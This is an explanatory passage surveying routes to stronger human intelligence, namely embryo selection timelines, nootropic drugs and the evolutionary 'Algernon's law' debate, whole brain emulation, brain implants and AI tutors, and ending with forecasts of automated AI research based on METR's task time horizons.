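The delays before repeated selection produces adults could add up. Suppose the first child from laboratory-made eggs is born in 2040, and doctors observe such children for ten years before allowing repeated selection. The first child of repeated selection would then be born around 2050 and turn 25 in 2075. If these children proved less able or less healthy than their genetic scores had predicted, scientists might not find out until the 2060s, and children born through an improved method would not be adults until nearly the end of the century.

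## Why drug routes may be underestimated: the argument to 2026

A drug that raised general ability would help adults at once, while the benefits of embryo selection and editing would not come until a generation had grown up. Even so, some of the keenest supporters of human enhancement see no future in drugs. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls nootropics (drugs and supplements meant to improve thinking) "weaksauce". Trials seem to support this view, since the best-studied drugs raise scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 SD on average. Defenders of drug research reply that sceptics rely too much on a theoretical argument about evolution, and that researchers have hardly begun to look for drugs that would help healthy people.

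### Algernon's law

The theoretical argument is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. Yudkowsky (1996) stated it in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."

Suppose that greater intelligence, other things being equal, helped people's ancestors leave more descendants. If a simple mutation could have raised it without drawbacks, that mutation would probably have appeared and spread to everyone. Any simple improvement that people still lack must therefore have a drawback, or be one that evolution could not produce. Many drugs do roughly what a mutation could do, such as making a receptor respond more strongly or an enzyme work more slowly. Sceptics therefore expect a drug meant to raise intelligence to fail or to have harmful side effects.

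The psychologists Hills and Hertwig used this argument against a 2008 essay in *Nature*, which had grouped enhancing drugs with education and information technology. According to Scientific American's *Are we as smart or dumb as we can get*, they replied that natural selection acts on memory and attention but not on calculus courses. A new course can be an improvement without raising the question of why people didn't evolve it.

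Yudkowsky stated the law in a guide to improving the brain by surgery, and did not intend it as a reason to give up. He compared it with Murphy's law, which engineers keep in mind without taking literally. By 2002 he had softened his wording to "probably a net evolutionary disadvantage".

The law also covers less than people often suppose. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford, called nootropics without side effects very unlikely, and Carl Feynman added that the law rules them out. Michael Bowling objected that the law doesn't limit how much an individual can gain. It implies only that the gain would put the survival of that person's genes at risk, a risk many people would accept.

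### Three kinds of exception

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) later worked out when the law should not apply. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, they suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why people have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

One reason is that conditions have changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is a trivial one for most people in rich countries. A hunter-gatherer who became absorbed in one thing might miss a predator, while an office worker has to concentrate for hours. Methylphenidate helps people concentrate, so it may correct a balance that suited an older way of life. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, which let people sleep less. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists understand its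 other functions poorly, so losing some of it may do harm that nobody has noticed.

People may also want something that evolution did not favour. The contraceptive pill is a clear example, since natural selection is unlikely to favour an easy way to avoid having children. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, apply this to an imaginary memory pill. If people lack better memories only because natural selection favoured memory less than people value it, the pill should have some effect that would have left their ancestors with fewer descendants. Its developers should be able to name that effect and judge it acceptable. If they can't name it, the effect may be a delayed or subtle harm. For example, scientists engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories and later found that the mice were more sensitive to pain.

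The remaining exceptions are improvements that evolution could not reach, or has not reached yet. Only about 35% of adults worldwide can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, because the mutations that allow it have been spreading for just 5,000 to 10,000 years. Lactase pills let other adults digest it right away. Natural selection is slow when an advantage is small. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

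Finney (2002) doubted the law for this reason. Human intelligence has had perhaps 50,000 generations to develop, equivalent to about six years for bacteria that divide every hour, so evolution may have missed some simple improvements. This is plausible for a mutation with an advantage of 0.01%, for which the same spread would take about 92,000 generations, more than there have been. At 0.1%, there has been enough time if the mutation arose early enough. Evolution's slowness would therefore mainly explain missed improvements that made little difference to survival and reproduction. A few of these could still improve thinking a great deal, if the extra energy they required, which no longer matters, almost cancelled out the benefit.

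These exceptions refute the claim that a drug for intelligence is impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that one exists. Of the three drugs used as examples, only methylphenidate acts on thinking, and its average effect is small. Contraceptive and lactase pills work well because their makers knew which hormones or enzyme to supply, but nobody knows of a comparable substance for general ability.

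### Do sceptics assume that the brain is perfect?

In BLTC's *Smart Drugs 2*, a 1998 book review revised in 2021, the philosopher David Pearce accuses sceptics of a "Panglossian paradigm", the belief that the brain is so finely tuned that any tinkering must do more harm than good. His main evidence is that drugs blocking acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, impair memory and concentration, while drugs increasing it can improve performance slightly.

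The harm from blocking acetylcholine is weak support for Pearce, because lowering the level would do harm even if the normal level were ideal. The benefit from increasing acetylcholine is better evidence, but that benefit is easiest to explain in people with Alzheimer's disease, who have lost many of the cells that release acetylcholine.

The charge is also unfair to Bostrom and Sandberg, who look for places where evolution fell short. They answered a similar criticism in their 2021 update by pointing out that exaggerating evolution's skill makes their test too strict. They would then reject some good drugs, but any drug that still passed would look more promising.

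Pearce describes the field as full of self-deception and salesmanship, with few large, long-term trials. He also warns that boosting one signalling system tends to provoke unwanted responses from others, and that raising acetylcholine alone can lower mood. His own forecast about ampakines did badly. He wrote that research on them suggested drugs would "soon" sharpen the minds of healthy young adults, but the most advanced ampakine failed its 2004 trial in patients.

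In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) looks to genetics for large gains. He argues that designers can make several genetic changes together, even if each would be harmful alone, whereas natural selection needs each step to be an improvement. For instance, somebody who copied the Doogie mice's memory gene could add a second variant that reduces pain. He describes today's designer drugs as short-acting, with benefits that do not build up. He and the sceptics roughly agree on what current drugs can do.

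The evolutionary argument also affects what people choose to fund. JanBrauner (2019) reports in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* that it often comes up when members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most useful causes to support, discuss enhancement research. He offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples, but neither is a simple way to make a healthy, well-rested person more intelligent. Iodine supplements prevent the damage done by a diet low in iodine and don't similarly help people who already get enough, while coffee mostly makes people more alert.

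### What the trials could have missed

The practical arguments for drugs are stronger than the evolutionary ones. Companies have little reason to test drugs on healthy people, because regulators approve treatments for disease, as the developers of memory drugs learned around 2001. They have even less reason to test older drugs such as methylphenidate. Any manufacturer can sell these, so if one company paid for a trial with thousands of healthy volunteers, its competitors would benefit too.

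These incentives help explain why the evidence is so thin, but they can't explain the failure of Dart NeuroScience, which had plenty of money.

Most of the evidence comes from single-dose trials. These are a reasonable way to test a stimulant but a poor way to test a drug that speeds up learning, because someone who learned 10% faster might show almost no improvement on the day of the trial and still be well ahead after a year of study.

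An average can also hide large differences between people. If modafinil raised the scores of one person in five by 0.6 SD and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.12 SD, which is what the 2020 review by Roberts and colleagues found. We can't tell from that review whether this happened, because distinguishing a strong responder from someone who had a good day requires testing the same person many times.

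People can do this themselves by taking a drug or an identical placebo in random order and recording their results. If a person's results vary from day to day half as much as results vary between people, a gain of 0.6 SD would usually show up after about 11 days on the drug and 11 on placebo. A gain of 0.12 SD would take around 280 days of each. Self-experiments can therefore help people find out whether they are strong responders, but are nearly useless for measuring the average effect. They also reveal little about anyone else, as Gwern warns in *Notes on nootropics I tried, and my experiments*.

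A drug that worked could spread quickly, and Pearce notes that people who dislike its effects can stop taking it. Wood (2013), in *The coming revolution in mental enhancement*, described a scenario in which, by 2018, 10% of people in the developed world would regularly take drugs that noticeably improved their mental performance. Demand has grown since then, but the noticeable improvement has not arrived.

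### Reopening childhood learning

The most interesting untried idea is to give adults back some of a child's capacity to learn. A single hormone can set off a large, coordinated change in the body. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests looking for similar master signals in the brain, including those active in childhood, when learning comes easily. A drug that imitated such a signal would switch on a whole programme that the body already has, so it would not have to adjust thousands of genes separately.

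Bostrom and Sandberg's question is a good test of this idea. Why does the body stop producing these signals when it evidently can? If it stops to save energy, the prospects are fairly good. Although a newborn's brain uses about 60% of the body's resting energy, adults today could easily eat more. But if the brain becomes less changeable to protect what it has learned, a drug that reversed this might put an adult's existing skills at risk. The essay also mentions that the brain may permanently remove some long-distance connections after childhood, in which case no signal could restore the lost ability.

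Even if this worked, it might not raise general ability, because children pick up languages and accents more easily than adults but do not reason better. The author had not looked into the idea enough to know whether it made sense.

### The case against weak methods

That author, who writes as TsviBT, made a fuller case against drugs and other weak methods in 2026. TsviBT calls a method weak if it adds less than 1 SD of intelligence and strong if it adds more than 2.5 SDs, or about 38 IQ points. TsviBT thinks the apparent ease of developing weak methods is largely an illusion.

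Most proposed methods improve alertness, focus or mood. These improvements are useful, but they probably don't raise the limit on how complicated an idea someone can understand. The methods also combine badly, because a second stimulant acts on much the same systems as the first, and beyond some point more stimulation makes thinking worse. Very different methods, such as a learning drug and a brain implant, might combine better, but someone would have to invent both.

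Small gains are also difficult to measure. Practice raises IQ test scores, some effects may take weeks to appear, and self-experimenting enthusiasts may fool themselves or exaggerate. Even a proven method may not become widespread. TsviBT estimates that at least a quarter of American adults sleep poorly, even though sleeping well improves thinking and costs nothing.

TsviBT's deepest objection is that researchers need a way to find out which changes would raise general intelligence. Geneticists can learn this from natural differences between people, and the same data that support a small gain from choosing one embryo also point towards much larger ones. Research on stimulants offers no similar path to larger gains, because finding the best dose of modafinil doesn't teach a scientist how to make something ten times as effective.

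The objection about information is convincing for existing drugs, but the general argument is partly circular. If a weak method has good evidence, TsviBT tends to count it as an early version of a strong one, which leaves only poorly supported methods in the weak category. TsviBT admits that the concept is muddled and that some of the arguments may be true by definition. TsviBT also warns that the essay is not thoroughly researched, and that one effective new drug that could reach many people would overturn most of it.

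TsviBT even suspects that some moderately easy gains remain. General ability may depend on many separate parts of the brain, each of which could be improved very slightly. If so, ten drugs that act in different ways might add 0.1 SD each and 1 SD together. Testing them one at a time would take about 3,200 people per drug. But if the drugs were safe to combine and didn't interfere with one another, a single trial of 3,200 people could test all ten by giving each person a random selection. TsviBT would like to see a determined, well-documented search for such methods.

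### What a small gain would be worth

TsviBT uses an example to compare weak and strong methods. About one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, which is 4 SDs above average. Suppose a random 10% of people use a method that adds 0.5 SD. Users who would otherwise have scored above 152.5, about one in 4,300, now score above 160, so scores above 160 become 7.3 times as common among users. The other 90% of people stay the same, so the total number of people above 160 rises to about 1.6 times what it was (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.3).

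The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including gains as small as the average effects of modafinil and methylphenidate.

| Gain | Share of people using it | IQs above 160 among users | IQs above 160 in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 10% | 1.5 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| 0.2 SD | 10% | 2.3 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.5 SD | 10% | 7.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 SD | Everyone | 7.3 times | 7.3 times |
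| 3 SDs | 1% | 5,000 times | 51 times |

A method that adds 3 SDs would match the weak method's 1.6 if only about one person in 8,000 used it. TsviBT's rule of thumb is that a weak method needs at least a hundred times as many users for the same effect, which, if anything, understates the difference in this case.

Even the small increases in the first two rows are probably too high for existing drugs. The calculation treats a better score on a laboratory test as a gain in general ability and assumes that the most able people benefit as much as everyone else. In the 2023 knapsack trial, people who did well on placebo tended to do worse on the drugs. If that pattern is real, these drugs could raise the average while reducing the number of people performing at the very top.

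The comparison also leaves out time. On the previous section's example dates, the first adults produced by repeated embryo selection would turn 25 in 2075. A drug that added 0.5 SD and went on sale in 2035 could help scientists for forty years before then, including those working on stronger methods. TsviBT acknowledges this advantage of treating adults. But no such drug exists, and 0.5 SD is more than twice the average effect of methylphenidate.

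### Neglected, but not yet promising

The weak incentives and the limits of the trials show that drug research for healthy people is neglected. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that drugs can never do much, but it is not evidence that a powerful drug exists, because a proper search may still find none.

Evidence that drugs are promising would have to come from a mechanism. The best candidate so far is attention, because modern life plausibly requires a different kind of attention from the one that evolved, and methylphenidate has a measurable effect on it. But better attention is a limited gain. Childhood learning could matter more, though there is no drug for it yet.

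Drugs can have much larger effects than natural genetic variants. Common variants of the gene for the enzyme that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, while statins often lower it by a third or more. Sceptics argue that a drug imitating a common variant linked to intelligence would achieve almost nothing, because each variant has a tiny effect, but a drug acting on the same target could conceivably do more. However, most of the variants found so far do not point to an obvious target, and many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is still growing.

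A drug that helps some healthy adults by the equivalent of a few IQ points is therefore plausible, and better trials might find one among the drugs already on sale. A gain of 2.5 SDs is less plausible, since nobody has proposed a drug with a known mechanism that could produce it. Defenders of drug routes have given few dates, and the two clearest, Wood's five years and Pearce's "soon", were too early.

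## Why computational routes may be underestimated: brain emulation, implants and software to 2026

TsviBT is as dismissive of most computational routes as of drugs. The quick verdicts at the end of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* are "weaksauce" for brain-computer interfaces and "no" for large language models. Yet computational methods have advantages over genetic ones. Nobody has to wait for a child to grow up, engineers can test some new versions within days, and better AI may speed up the work. How much these advantages matter depends on whether the aim is to copy a brain into a computer, connect a living brain to one, or give a person better software.

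### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would produce software that behaves as one particular brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish it from simulation, which only has to match the brain's outward behaviour, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event, if there was one.

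The attraction of this route is that nobody needs to understand how a brain produces intelligence. Researchers need only a full list of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to the others. They would work in four steps:

1. *Recording.* They measure how neurons behave in living animals, with electrodes or with dyes and proteins that glow when a cell is active.
2. *Scanning.* They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
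3. *Reconstruction.* Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. *Simulation.* A computer runs the wiring diagram with the rules from the recordings, and the researchers connect it to a real or simulated body to see whether it behaves like the original.

An emulation of an average person would have average intelligence. It could become superhuman only if somebody ran it faster, combined many copies or found changes that improved it.

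### Dates for emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain. The date depended on how much biological detail the emulation needed, which nobody knew.

| Detail in the model | Operations per second | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons that fire or stay silent | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
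| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical model is detailed enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century". On the slower trend, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which moves the estimate from 2068 to 2049. Prices on the faster trend were too low, since Frontier, the supercomputer that passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022, cost about $600 million. Like Moravec's dates, these estimates cover only hardware.

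Neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in 2024 and asked when somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species so closely that its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
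|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is less precise than it looks. Participants had to pick from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so anyone thinking of 2115 had to answer 2125. The response rate was only 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists. Respondents also disagreed about whether emulation from a preserved brain is possible even in theory. Their median probability that it is possible was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from the same brain while it was alive.

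People who extrapolate from technological trends give earlier dates. Igarashi, in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, expects a cell-by-cell simulation of a mouse brain around 2034, of a marmoset brain around 2044 and of a human brain probably later. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the field, suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, quotes these figures with his caveats that the forecast assumes a much smaller brain has already been emulated and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. A 50-year delay would put human emulation in the late 2090s, not so far from the neuroscientists' median.

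### The largest maps and simulations

In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly. It covers the brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly's. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail was a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

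The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, from 1986, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

Most of that money would pay people to correct the software's mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse map would need $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking. AI has since reduced some important kinds of error at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think checking may now cost about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to roughly $400–600 million. This is the best evidence that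 emulation is underestimated, because a forecaster who assumed in 2023 that people would do the checking would have overestimated the cost more than tenfold.

Simulations have already reached the size of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer. The program drew the connections at random, using brain scans only to decide how often one small region should connect to another, so the model isn't a copy of anyone's brain. The connections also never change, so the model can't learn. Because they are random and fixed, the program can save memory by discarding them and recreating them from a random seed when it needs them. A real person's connections would have to be measured and stored.

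Other simulations model fewer neurons in more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons that tracks the electrical activity in many parts of each one.

A new Stanford project also promises a "digital twin" of the human brain, but it has a different aim. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years and train an AI model on the data. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which show the combined activity of many neurons but not the connections between them. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the model would be a simulation, more like the diary model than an emulation.

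### The missing rules

A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a nervous system. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for four decades, but they still can't emulate it faithfully. The best model can crawl but cannot learn. The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how strongly one affects another. Recordings of neural activity could supply the missing information, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The record is about half of the neurons for the worm and 80% of the brain for a young zebrafish.

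Learning is harder still to emulate, because neuroscientists can describe fairly well what a neuron does within a second but know much less about how connections change over hours and days. The microscopes that can show individual connections throughout a brain require dead tissue, so nobody can use them to look at the same connection before and after it changes. An emulation without the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no lasting memories. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, recognisable but with altered moods and learning.

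Supporters of brain mapping expect AI to help here too. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that it will drive most further progress, including better predictive models of neural circuits. But AI can't speed up every step. According to the 2026 analysis, if AGI arrived tomorrow, working out the rules would still take an estimated 3 to 12 months, partly because laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. The total would be 7 to 20 months, even with AGI doing all the analysis.

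The finished emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. Cheaper chips would weaken the objection about cost, but the one about timing is stronger, because the quickest way to emulation depends on AI that could already do most of the work people want emulations for.

### Connecting a brain to a computer

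Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. An implant reads them through electrodes in or on the brain, and software learns from examples which patterns occur when, say, the user tries to move a hand to the left. An implant can also write, by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Writing anything complicated is harder, because nobody knows which pattern of pulses would give a person a useful idea.

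Existing implants restore abilities that patients have lost. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a forecast by a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, reports that people with Neuralink's implant use it to control a virtual hand and play games. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant given to a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. With its 256 electrodes, he produced about 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy. This was an enormous improvement for him, but healthy people speak at around 150 words a minute, so the same device would be no use to them.

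Elon Musk, a founder of Neuralink, said in Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017) that implants for people without disabilities were "about 8 to 10 years away", or between 2025 and 2027. The company implanted its first human patient, a paralysed man, only in January 2024. In June 2025 it presented a plan to reach 3,000 channels per implant in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. More channels should help a patient type faster or see more detail through a visual implant, but neither would make a healthy person more intelligent.

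| Implant or forecast | Connections |
|---|---|
| Speech trial, 2024 | 256 |
| Neuralink's first implant in a person, 2024 | 1,024 |
| Neuralink's plan for 2028 | Over 25,000 |
| GESDA, ten years ahead | Up to 50,000 |
| TsviBT's guess at what a major gain would need | Over 1,000,000 |
| GESDA, 25 years ahead | Millions |

GESDA expects cognitive enhancement only with the millions of electrodes in the last row, around 2050. It forecasts 10,000 electrodes in five years, for treating spinal injuries, and a fivefold increase in the five years after that. At that pace, implants would pass a million electrodes about 20 years from now. Reaching millions by around 2050 therefore requires no faster growth than GESDA already expects, but it does require better materials, because today's stiff electronics fit poorly in soft tissue that moves.

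TsviBT points out that current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. The number of dead cells might be tolerable in itself, since a million electrodes that killed ten neurons each would destroy about one in 1,600 of the cortex's 16 billion neurons. But the losses would be concentrated around the electrodes, where the implant needs healthy cells, and inserting so many could also cause bleeding and scarring.

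TsviBT's most interesting proposal is an implant that would connect distant parts of the same brain. The neurons would learn to use the new links, so no one would have to program a computer to communicate with them. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Connecting two people's brains might take a hundredth as many electrodes, or roughly 10,000, the number Neuralink planned for 2027. If that plan succeeds, researchers could test the idea decades before GESDA's date for enhancement. But TsviBT doubts that two connected people would solve problems much better than two people talking, and no experiment has yet shown that an implant raises a healthy person's general ability.

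### Thinking with software

A person with pen and paper can multiply numbers too large to multiply in their head. Some philosophers conclude that the paper is part of the thinking. By the same argument, a person working with a good AI system is already an enhanced thinker, much as Vinge said in 1993 of people with workstations. GESDA similarly describes mental processes as already extending beyond the brain, and expects AI to extend memory, learning and decision-making further.

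This is a reasonable way to describe performance, since somebody who needs a working program may not care whether the skill behind it was the programmer's or the AI's. But cognitive enhancement means raising the person's own abilities, so testing for it requires measuring how well the person performs without the AI.

AI tutors are meant to pass such a test, because their purpose is to leave the student knowing more. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) tested its own Gemini tutor and found that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used it raised maths scores by 0.26 SD, more than a typical year's progress. This would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The strongest students gained most.

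*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found only small gains from the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar without the tutor, which pupils seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors, at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

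These trials are compatible, since the students, subjects and ways of using the tutor all differed. Together they show that giving students an AI tutor does not reliably make them learn more. Even in Sierra Leone, the gain was in school mathematics, and nobody has shown that the pupils became better at unrelated tasks.

How the software helps seems to matter a good deal. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so even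 the better version left no clear gain in ability.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. Working without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, but a drop of that size is worrying.

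### The person's share of the work

The strongest reason to think that people underestimate software is how quickly developers can test it. Large drug trials in healthy people are rare, but a company with millions of users can randomly assign thousands of them to two versions of a tutor in a day, keep the better one and start again. TsviBT objects that tools for thinking are hard to improve because nobody can inspect thinking to find mistakes. That makes the tools harder to design, but developers can still learn what works by measuring how well people perform afterwards without them, though so far they have had more reason to measure whether users come back.

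Software also has a speed advantage over genetics. Developers could test hundreds of versions of a learning program before a child from an embryo selected today grew up, and adults could use each improvement as soon as it appeared. If any version produced even a small lasting gain in general ability, it could reach far more people than embryo selection. But fast testing helps only if such a gain is possible, and decades of educational software have not produced a proven one.

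Better AI may make it harder to improve the person. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls a 2005 tournament in which people using ordinary computers beat a powerful chess machine, and two amateurs with three computers won the event. Human judgement about when and how to use the programs decided the results. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Teams of people and computers play far better than in 2005, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the programs.

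The same could happen in other kinds of work. A person with an AI system will probably accomplish more each year, and for a time the two may do better together than either would alone. But once the AI does nearly all the thinking, a forecast of what the pair can do becomes a forecast of machine intelligence.

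## Models of automated AI research, 2025

In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain. By 2025 many forecasters had turned to the narrower question of when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers. Once it can, each generation of AI will help build the next, much as Good expected in 1965, and when superintelligence arrives will depend largely on how much faster research becomes.

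Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, combined the two questions. Both still used the brain to estimate the computing power AGI would need, but they also divided AI research into many tasks that AI takes over one by one, so progress speeds up before AGI arrives. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, and GATE's middle settings give 2034. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

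The AI Futures Project stopped basing its forecasts on the human brain altogether. It thought the best evidence was now how quickly AI was improving at long programming tasks, which METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models, had begun to measure.

### Timing the tasks on people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR tested AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four names. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, timed them, and estimated the times for the rest. Each AI model tried every task about eight times.

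Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fitted a curve that amounts to this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio for o3 is five, the curve gives it a 95% chance of success on a four-minute task, 80% on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 20% on a task of about nine hours.

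GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days).

### From minutes to months

METR extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a person a month of working time, or 167 hours. It chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to become useful. Starting from o3, the calculation is short:

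1. 167 hours is 91 times as long as 110 minutes.
2. Reaching 91 times the length takes about 6.5 doublings.
3. At 207 days each, 6.5 doublings take 3.7 years.
4. Counting from April 2025, AI reaches month-long tasks in December 2028.

METR's central estimate was slightly later, mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the long-run trend. The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times and longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) expressed fair confidence only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year, and the table's rows span that range.

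| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | December 2026 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | August 2028 | October 2029 |
| 207 days | December 2028 | January 2031 | November 2032 |
| 12 months | October 2031 | May 2035 | September 2038 |

Even if METR's horizons were ten times too long, the forecast date for month-long tasks would move by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years on the main trend. The doubling time matters more, and in 2025 it was uncertain. Models released in 2024 and early 2025 had improved faster than the long-run trend, and extrapolating from them alone made the forecast about two and a half years earlier. But there were only seven such models, too few to tell whether the change would last.

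It is also unclear how a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would translate to real work. A program can mark METR's tasks, while real projects often have vague goals and involve other people. Models did worse on the messier tasks, although they were improving on them at a similar rate to the others. The horizon also depends on which people are timed for comparison. In METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the programmers who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors might therefore be 7 to 24 minutes measured against maintainers.

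*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that how long a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, which can fail at simple spatial puzzles but quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time. It also calculates that models need about 14 months of progress to go from a 50% success rate on a task to 80%. A company would probably need the higher rate to replace its programmers.

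### The feedback loop in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* two weeks after METR's first results. In the scenario, the feedback loop starts in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder that the group adopted later. A company reaches the superhuman coder milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

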